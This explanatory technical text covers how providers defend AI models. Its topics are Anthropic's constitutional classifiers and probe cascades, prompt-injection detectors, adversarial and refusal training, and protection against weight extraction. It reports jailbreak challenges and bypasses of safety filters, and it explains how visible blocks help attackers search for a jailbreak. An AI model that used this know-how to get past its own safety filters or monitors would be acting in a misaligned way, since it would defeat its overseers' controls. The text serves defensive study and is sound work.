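Delaying action against a suspected attacker reveals less about the detector than acting at once. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at fixed query counts, each about 10 per cent higher than the last, so that an attacker can't tell exactly which query caused the ban. This gives the attacker at most 10 per cent more queries per account. With silent logging, the provider answers every query normally and records the match for later. The attacker learns nothing about the detector but gets all the answers, and a search of 150 queries may finish before anyone reads the log. Logging therefore suits services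 that can still act after they have answered. For example, a website could label an uploaded picture "allowed" but still have a person check it before publication if its fingerprint matches a series of earlier uploads.

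## Filters that judge each exchange

A jailbreak may take only one query, and comparing it with the query history does not help if no earlier query resembles it. The provider then has to judge the exchange from the customer's prompt and the model's answer alone. Most providers of language models do this with stateless filters, which are usually smaller language models that score each text for how likely it is to contain something forbidden. If the score passes a threshold, the service refuses the request or cuts the answer short.

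### Checking the prompt and the answer

An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model starts to answer, so blocking an open request for a poison recipe uses none of the main model's compute. But it has to predict what the answer will contain, and a prompt that resembles chemistry homework can lead to a dangerous answer. An output classifier scores the answer itself, so it can catch a recipe even when the request looks innocent.

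Customers expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier can't wait for the end. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that gives a new score after every token. For an answer of T tokens, with a label y that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, training reduces

λ·L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as this estimate moves away from the label. L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of L_text.

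If the threshold is 0.8 and the scores after four successive words are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.85, the service stops at the fourth word and the customer keeps the first three. It stops even if the next words would have brought the score back down to 0.2. The highest score so far therefore determines whether the service stops, and Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each separate score with that maximum during training.

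### How Anthropic trained and tested its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained their classifiers on artificial examples. They started from a constitution, a set of written rules naming permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Without the permitted subjects, the classifier would refuse too much. A language model without refusal training wrote prompts and answers for every subject on the list. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless texts from contractors. If a new danger appears, the provider can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

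The tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs correct help at every step. If a weaker jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

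Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report at first seemed to, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. A provider therefore has to test the software around the classifier as well.

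The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which no provider could accept. The 3,000 hours of testing are evidence that a very strict filter can resist attacks, but they don't show whether a filter that refuses few enough ordinary requests to be usable could do the same.

To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues added many more permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. Before publication, they used automated tests rather than having a team of people attack it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Some of the attacks used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the share of refused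 conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over a combined total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

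The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though a provider would normally repair them as it learned of new attacks. Even so, the universal jailbreak shows that people who can keep adjusting their attacks do better than the 4.4 per cent average for ready-made attacks in the automated test.

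### How a cascade lowers the cost

Scoring the prompt and the answer separately misses some answers that are harmful only in light of the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. It used 50 per cent more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the researchers looked for ways to run it less often.

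Their solution was a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a more accurate and expensive one, which decides whether to refuse. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the cheap one passes on a share r, the average cost is

c₁ + r·c₂

In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges to it. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, running it alone on 1,000 exchanges takes 1,000 units. The cascade takes about 333 units for the first classifier and 100 for the second, or 433 in all. The first classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that, so further savings have to come mainly from the first stage.

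The arrangement also makes first-stage false alarms less of a problem, because a customer whose harmless question triggers the first classifier waits for a second check but still gets an answer. The provider can therefore set the first threshold low, and needs to, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage passes on 98 per cent of attacks and the second detects 95 per cent of those, the cascade stops 93 per cent of all attacks.

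OpenAI also uses two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast classifier first picks out texts about biology, and only those go to a second check that takes more compute. Recognizing biology is simpler than recognizing a jailbreak attempt, but it means that harmless texts, such as students' biology homework, also need the second check.

### Filters that use the model's own activations

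A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers as it processes a token. Normally it uses them for the next step and discards them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input:

pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b)

where aₜ holds the activations at token t, and training fits the weights w and the constant b. This is the logistic regression from the earlier example of model extraction, with activations in place of an input's features. The main model has already done the hard work, so the probe costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, a probe on all the layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

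Two adjustments made the probe much better. The first is to average wᵀaₜ + b over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a refusal. The second deals with a flaw in the labels, which apply to a whole exchange. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because half of its examples carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the penalty at each token the weight

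exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged value at token t and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, a token at −4 gets only 0.25 per cent of the weight if the only other token is at 2. The harmless paragraph then hardly counts, and the probe can give it a low score.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging the two did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is a reason to let the second stage decide.

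Under the definitions used so far, a probe counts as cloud-side filtering, since w and b are separate from the model's weights and the provider decides whether to run it. Someone who steals the weights can leave the probe out. But a probe resembles an in-model defence in that it works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to. The provider therefore has to train a new probe for each model, and nobody can add one to a model they reach only through an interface, whereas a separate text classifier can guard any model.

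The final system's first stage is a probe that passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic. By the same calculation, 1,000 exchanges use about 55 units, an eighth of what the first cascade uses. For the exchanges the probe passes on, the service combines the scores from both stages before it decides. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

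| Design | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing. According to Anthropic, it needs roughly 1 per cent of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4.0. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards.

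Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent figure is for the classifiers of early 2025, but the oldest design in the table refused only 0.073 per cent, so better training and thresholds must account for most of the fall. The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month in which the filter scored real traffic without acting on it. It includes any harmful requests the filter flagged, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be somewhat lower.

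### Filters in use in 2026

Anthropic's newer models have stricter filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests it believes to be harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger than before for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

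A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, and the customer sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a customer can trigger them with text they didn't write. No model answers requests to reveal hidden reasoning.

In the first bypass of Fable 5's filter, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. It argued that weaker models could do the same work and that the bypass had reached only into the filter's safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique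 in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often. That figure covers only one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the filter will block new ones.

Anthropic first blocked almost every biology question, then narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution in more detail and retraining the classifier cut switches by about 85 per cent. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers a switch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because the company now allows customers to look for vulnerabilities. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier.

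Refusals are also unevenly distributed, which a low average hides. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a set of professional tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of those it answered itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of those the safeguards diverted to it, and the combined pass rate was 22.0 per cent. If the combined rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks. A customer with similar work would trigger the filter often, even if it affected very few people overall.

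More accurate classifiers can't remove all of this unfairness, because legitimate users and attackers sometimes send identical requests. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing an exploit counts as high-risk dual use because professional testers routinely do it with their clients' permission. Anthropic blocks such requests on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to vetted users.

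### Detecting instructions in documents

An agent that reads email or web pages needs protection from prompt injection too. An injection detector scores each document or tool result before the model processes it. If the score is high, the service can remove the passage, mark it as suspicious for the model, or ask the user what to do.

A prompt injection detector is harder to build than a detector for forbidden subjects. A written rule can cover text about purifying a nerve agent, because the subject is the same wherever the text appears. A prompt injection can concern any subject, and it is an attack because someone without authority over the agent is trying to direct it. Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the signed form to the accounts office." The agent should send the form if the user asked it to do what the email requests, but not if the user asked for a summary. A detector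 that receives only the email has to classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Giving the detector the user's request as well helps when the request is narrow. It helps less when someone tells an agent to "deal with my inbox", which authorises many actions without specifying which. Ordinary documents such as recipes, installation guides and code comments also contain instructions, and an article about prompt injection may quote an attack word for word.

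False alarms become more likely as a task involves more documents. An agent may read 200 documents in one task. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per document and independent errors, about 18 per cent of tasks would have at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 1 per cent of tasks would require a rate of about 0.005 per cent per document.

A second check, made just before the agent acts, is easier because it compares the planned action with the user's request. If a user asked for a summary and the agent is about to send calendar entries to an unknown address, the two clearly do not match, whatever the document said. This check misses attacks that never lead to an unusual action, such as an instruction to leave a warning out of the summary, so it can supplement the detector but not replace it.

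### What a visible block reveals

An attacker can use refusals to search for wording that gets past the filter, much as label-only attacks use a model's labels to search for pixel changes that fool it. An answer that stops midway reveals more, because the attacker also sees roughly which passage raised the classifier's score. Holding back a few sentences until the classifier has scored them would make that passage harder to locate, but it would also briefly delay answers for every user.

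A stateless filter keeps no record of earlier attempts, so it is no more likely to block the hundredth than the first. If each attempt succeeded independently at the 4.4 per cent rate from Anthropic's automated test, 50 attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some questions are much better protected than others, but an attacker who learns from each refusal should also improve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts using automated tools outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, though this took substantial effort.

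An attacker would learn less from hidden interventions than from visible blocks. Anthropic abandoned its hidden interventions on Fable 5 after protests, although Fortune (2026) reports that they would have affected only about 0.03 per cent of traffic. With visible blocks, the provider needs another way to raise the cost of searching for a jailbreak. It can charge for blocked requests, as Anthropic does on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the categories where it has the fewest false positives.

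Blocked exchanges are also useful evidence if the provider keeps a record of them. After its public challenge, Anthropic suggested that a provider could look more closely at users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. If ordinary customers each send 200 messages a month and the filter wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of messages at random, about one customer in 6,500 would get three or more refusals in a month. Someone searching for a jailbreak could get that many in minutes.

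A toxicologist could also reach a limit of three refusals a month. If the filter refused 2 per cent of her questions, she would have about a 76 per cent chance of reaching it in a month of 200 messages. The provider should therefore have a person review the account rather than close it automatically. An attacker with many accounts can stay under any such limit, so the provider also has to compare blocked prompts across accounts. With prompt injection, the account that triggers the detector usually belongs to the victim, so the provider would have to count by the website or sender that the injected text came from.

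Counting requires storage, which some business customers refuse. A stateless filter can score an exchange and then delete it, so it can operate under a contract that bars the provider from retaining data. Anthropic plans to offer these customers a system that keeps the records in cloud storage they control, and expects to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention.

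## Training the model itself to resist manipulation

Besides filtering a model's inputs and outputs, a provider can train the model itself to resist manipulation. This defence is part of the weights, so it still works when the model runs on a customer's phone, where the provider has no filter. For image classifiers, the main method is adversarial training, in which the developer alters pictures to fool the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for them.

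### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture with the correct label y, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization finds the change in S that most raises the current model's loss, and the outer minimization finds the weights that keep the loss lowest under such changes. For small photographs, S usually limits the change in each colour value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

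Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with the gradient search that a white-box attacker would use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out each training step roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
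2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every colour value, and move each value two levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than eight levels from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using their correct labels.

A colour value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random change puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first two steps move it to 105 and then 107. The third step would take it to 109, which is over the limit, so it is set to 108.

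Training only on altered pictures can make a model worse on ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a loss called TRADES, which has a separate term for each aim:

L(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered pictures. In the second, D measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the attacker alters the picture, and β sets the term's weight. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

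Longer training can also make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks when the developer first reduces the size of the weight adjustments, but falls as training continues. A developer who watches only the training loss would miss this, so it is worth periodically testing the model on a separate set of attacked pictures and keeping the version that performs best on them.

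### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 94.78 per cent without an attack to 0.00 per cent with one. Mądry and colleagues reported 46 per cent accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained model, and AutoAttack reduced this only to 44.04 per cent.

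*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each test and the ordinary model that did best on unaltered pictures.

| Test set | Largest change per colour value | Robust model, unaltered | Robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
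| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap between the robust and ordinary models comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same architecture, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A loss of 8.5 points means 85 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary pictures. These averages include older models, and recent ones tend to lose less.

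All three robust models in the table use an addition called MeanSparse. Inside a network, each feature varies around an average value. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step that replaces values close to the average with the average itself, so that an attacker can't exploit small variations. A developer can add this step after training. It makes the network's response flat in places, much as rounding colour values does, which could hide gradients from an attacker without making the model more robust. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square, works without gradients, so the test should catch the worst cases of this. Results from an attack designed for MeanSparse would be stronger evidence.

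The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the amount of computation required may be one reason for the lack of progress. A training step with ten attack moves per batch takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from many smaller training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

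They also found that the limit is partly due to the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best classifier, and could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them. A change of eight levels can be enough to make people mistake a blurry 32-by-32-pixel horse for something else. Assuming people would label all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would also be about 90 per cent. The sample of people was tiny, but the result suggests that a classifier that scored 100 per cent would be wrong about what some of the altered pictures show.

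### What the training does not cover

If the loss were small for every change in S, no attack within S could succeed. Adversarial training doesn't prove that the loss is small everywhere in S, because the ten moves may miss the worst change. It also gives no assurance about changes outside S.

The choice of S greatly affects the results. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel also lists a test that limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The best model scores 87.3 per cent under this limit, compared with 75.3 per cent under the limit of 8/255 per value. Larger changes are much harder to resist. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 46.95 to 11.48 per cent, depending on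 the size of the change.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within either limit. Those who cropped and blurred logos to get past the phishing detector changed many pixels by far more than eight levels. A provider can also train the model on cropped and blurred pictures, but it must anticipate each kind of change.

These figures are for attackers who have the model's weights, and attackers without them do worse. The CIFAR-10 model that was 46 per cent accurate in Mądry and colleagues' white-box tests was more than 64 per cent accurate against attacks prepared without access to its weights.

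### A guarantee from random noise

In randomised smoothing, the service makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The result of the vote can't change as long as the total length of the attacker's change is less than

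R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

Moving a picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. However the model assigns its labels, the leader's share stays at or above Φ(1.28 − d/σ) and the runner-up's share stays at or below Φ(−1.28 + d/σ). With σ = 0.5, both bounds reach 50 per cent at d = 0.64, so the leader still wins at any shorter distance.

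Unlike a test score, this certificate covers every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who has the weights. It guarantees that the label will stay the same, but not that the label is correct. It also covers only changes that are small in total length. A length of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, changes each value by about three levels out of 255. Changing every value by eight levels, the usual limit, gives a length of 1.74, which is well outside the radius. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an even spread allows less than half a level per value. Rotating or cropping a picture usually changes it by much more than the radius allows.

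The provider has to estimate p_A by running the model many times. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the provider can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.933. With σ at 0.5, this certifies a radius of 0.75 at most. Certifying a radius of 1.60 takes 10,000 copies that all agree, so the provider pays for thousands of model runs to answer one customer query. Using fewer copies is cheaper but makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong winner.

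Noise also hides details that the model needs. Developers train the model on noisy pictures to compensate, but it still makes more mistakes as σ increases. More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If p_A is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and 0.7 at σ = 1, and the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, the radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52.

A provider should also be careful about publishing the radius with each answer. The radius increases with the leading answer's share of the vote, so an attacker can use it as a score and search for changes that make it smaller.

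### Models that only look robust

Some training methods cause gradient masking, which makes attacks fail by hiding the gradient even though the adversarial examples still exist. The input transformations that Athalye and colleagues defeated had a similar effect, but gradient masking can also occur without any preprocessing.

Suppose the picture filter computes a logit z and returns σ(z) as its score for "banned", where σ is now the function that turns a logit into a probability. For one banned picture, z is 2 and the score is 0.88. If a developer multiplies every logit by 50, this logit becomes 100, the computer rounds the score to exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the loss is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, so the model appears robust in the test. But multiplying by 50 doesn't change the sign of any logit, so every label is the same and every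 adversarial example still works. An attacker with the weights can undo the change by dividing the logits by 50. An attacker without them can use a label-only search such as the Boundary Attack, which doesn't need a gradient.

Developers rarely hide a model's gradients deliberately, but training that rewards a model for surviving a weak attack can have that effect, because hiding the gradient is one way to survive. A better attack exposes the weakness. On an early version of RobustBench, from late 2020, four published defences had less than 1.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, though they scored between 89 and 94 per cent on unaltered pictures. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's designers tested more than 50 defended models, most were over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed. It also reports that even TRADES can mask gradients under some settings.

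A useful check is to raise the limit on pixel changes until the attack should always succeed. At 128 levels, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy stays high, the attack is faulty and its results at eight levels mean little. Passing this check doesn't prove that a model is robust, and Popovic and colleagues showed that the absence of other signs of masking doesn't prove it either.

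### Teaching a language model to refuse

Refusal training is the usual in-model defence against jailbreaks. Developers collect forbidden requests, pair them with suitable refusals and train the model to make those refusals likely. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model learns to refuse anything that contains certain words. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or another model grade the answers.

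A jailbreak works by making a forbidden request look unlike the examples the model was trained to refuse. If those examples are mostly direct questions, the same request may succeed when it is written as a story, translated into another language or split across several messages. Developers respond by adding successful jailbreaks to the next round of training, which is adversarial training with people or programs producing the attacks.

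In early 2025, Anthropic found that attacks using known tricks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model without classifiers, so ordinary safety training then gave little protection against them. The figure does not cover plain requests, which such training handles far better, and later models have had more training of this kind.

Further training can remove refusals as well as add them. Wang and Luan list harmful fine-tuning as an attack in its own right, in which someone puts malicious examples into the training data. Anyone with the weights can do this. Customers can also do it if a provider lets them fine-tune its models, so the provider has to check their examples and retest the refusals afterwards.

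### Ranking instructions by their source

To resist prompt injection, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. Refusing forbidden subjects doesn't stop these attacks, because an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary. A typical ranking of instruction sources puts the provider's rules first, then the developer's system prompt, then the user's messages. Documents, web pages and tool results come last and have no authority of their own.

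To train this, a developer can take an ordinary task, such as summarising an email, and save the model's answer. The developer then inserts an instruction into the email, for example to forward the user's calendar, and runs the task again. The saved summary becomes the preferred answer y⁺, and an answer that obeys the email becomes the rejected answer y⁻. A common training method, direct preference optimisation, reduces

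−ln σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), with r = ln(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

The input x is everything the model reads, including the altered email. Each r is the log of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, with r⁺ for the preferred answer and r⁻ for the rejected one. β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the loss. At the start, r⁺ and r⁻ are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves the probability of forwarding the calendar, r⁺ − r⁻ is ln 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

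The training data also need cases where the model should follow instructions in a document. A user who asks an agent to install a program from its manual wants the agent to follow the manual's steps. A model trained only on attacks would learn to ignore them. The ranking also fails if an attacker can forge the control tokens that mark each turn.

### Adversarial training against prompt injection

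A developer can extend this to attacks that change as the model improves. The objective has the same form as the one for pictures:

min over θ of the average over tasks of [ max over a in A of L(θ; request, document with a inserted) ]

A is now the set of texts an attacker might insert, and the loss is high when the model follows them. In practice, a second language model writes the injections. The developer runs the agent on each altered document, checks whether it carried out the inserted instruction, and rewards the attacking model for successes. The developer then trains the agent on the injections that worked and repeats the process.

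The inner maximum, the strongest attack on the current model, is much harder to approximate for text than for images. Words can't be changed in tiny steps, the way a pixel can be shifted by two levels out of 255, and there is no obvious limit on how far an injected text may differ from the original document. The attacking model may also end up repeating a few tricks that work, in which case the agent learns to resist little else. Developers therefore need to test the agent against attackers not used in its training, including people.

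Tests of a complete service often can't show how much the training contributed. In OpenAI's tests of reasoning extraction, for example, both the model and the safeguards around it had changed.

Average success rates also hide what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose that injections succeed 5 per cent of the time. Every task might be equally vulnerable, or a tenth of the tasks might fail half the time and the rest never. If attempts on the same task are independent, the share of tasks in which the attacker succeeds at least once is as follows:

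| Attempts per task | All tasks equally vulnerable | A tenth of tasks vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

If a provider publishes only the first row, customers cannot tell these cases apart. The difference matters for agents that read email or web pages, because an attacker can send a hundred emails without an account at the provider.

### Training against the recovery of weights

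Training can also make a model harder to copy. MISLEADER and DOGe train a model so that imitators learn less from its answers. A newer method is meant to prevent attackers from calculating the model's weights.

These attacks work on networks built from ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and return the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. As an attacker slowly changes the input, the network's output follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The size of the bend in each direction reveals the neuron's weights relative to one another. Attackers recover the first layer neuron by neuron, then use it to attack the next layer.

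Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, of North Carolina State University, tried to stop this by making neurons in the same layer alike, so that the attacker can't tell which neuron caused a bend. They add a penalty to the training:

task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons in a layer. For neurons with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.1, 0.3), the squared difference is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The factor λ sets how strongly the training pulls them together. Setting it too high would cost accuracy, since identical neurons do no more than one neuron can. Kurian and Aysu could limit the penalty to the first layer, because the attack needs that layer before it can recover the others.

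The defence adds no computation when the model answers queries. On seven networks that recognised handwritten digits, accuracy changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points, with an average close to zero. Attacks that recovered the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours had not recovered the protected ones after 48 hours. In one network, the estimated probability that a random input would let an attacker tell two neurons apart fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. The protection this gives is limited, though, because attackers choose their inputs and can try thousands. Kurian and Aysu say that the method doesn't improve security in theory and only makes the search harder in practice.

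Aysu predicted in an NC State announcement (2025) that attackers would eventually find a way round such measures. About a year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They attacked six protected networks, using the models the defence's designers had released. The original attack recovered none of the protected layer's neurons, but an attack adapted to the defence recovered the weights of all of them, up to an unknown scale and sign, with a relative error of at most about two parts in ten million. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence disrupted one step of the existing attack program but did not stop the information from reaching the attacker through the model's outputs.

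Even if the defence had held, it would have covered only one way of copying a model. It leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, so an attacker can still train a substitute on them, which is also how distillation of a language model works. It does not stop adversarial examples either. Kurian and Aysu exclude attacks that measure a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. They tested only small, fully connected networks, because nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of weight recovery on language models or on the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

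## Cloud-side filtering and in-model defences compared

A provider that hosts its own model can train it to resist attacks and also run filters around it. But many developers can do only one of these, because they can't retrain the model they use or can't control where it runs. The table compares in-model defences with the two kinds of cloud-side filtering, stateful detection and stateless filters.

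| | Stateful detection | Stateless filters | In-model defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depends on repeated queries | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on transfer attacks | Little on first use; can catch later copies | Can block them if the filter recognises the input | Can resist them if training covered similar changes |
| Protection when weights run on a user's device or leak | None | None once someone removes the filter | Stays with the weights, but the holder can retrain them |
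| Speed of repair | Fast for a threshold, slower for a new method | Fairly fast, since only the filter needs retraining | Slow, since the provider must retest the whole model and update every copy |
| False positives | 0% on varied pictures, up to 26% on successive film frames | 0.05% of traffic in one Anthropic trial, far more in some professions | No separate alarms, but more mistakes or needless refusals |
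| Running cost | Milliseconds per picture, and 1.6 GB per million fingerprints | About 1 to 24% of the main model's computing in Anthropic's systems | Usually nothing per query, but training costs much more |
| Data to keep | Earlier queries or their fingerprints | None | None |

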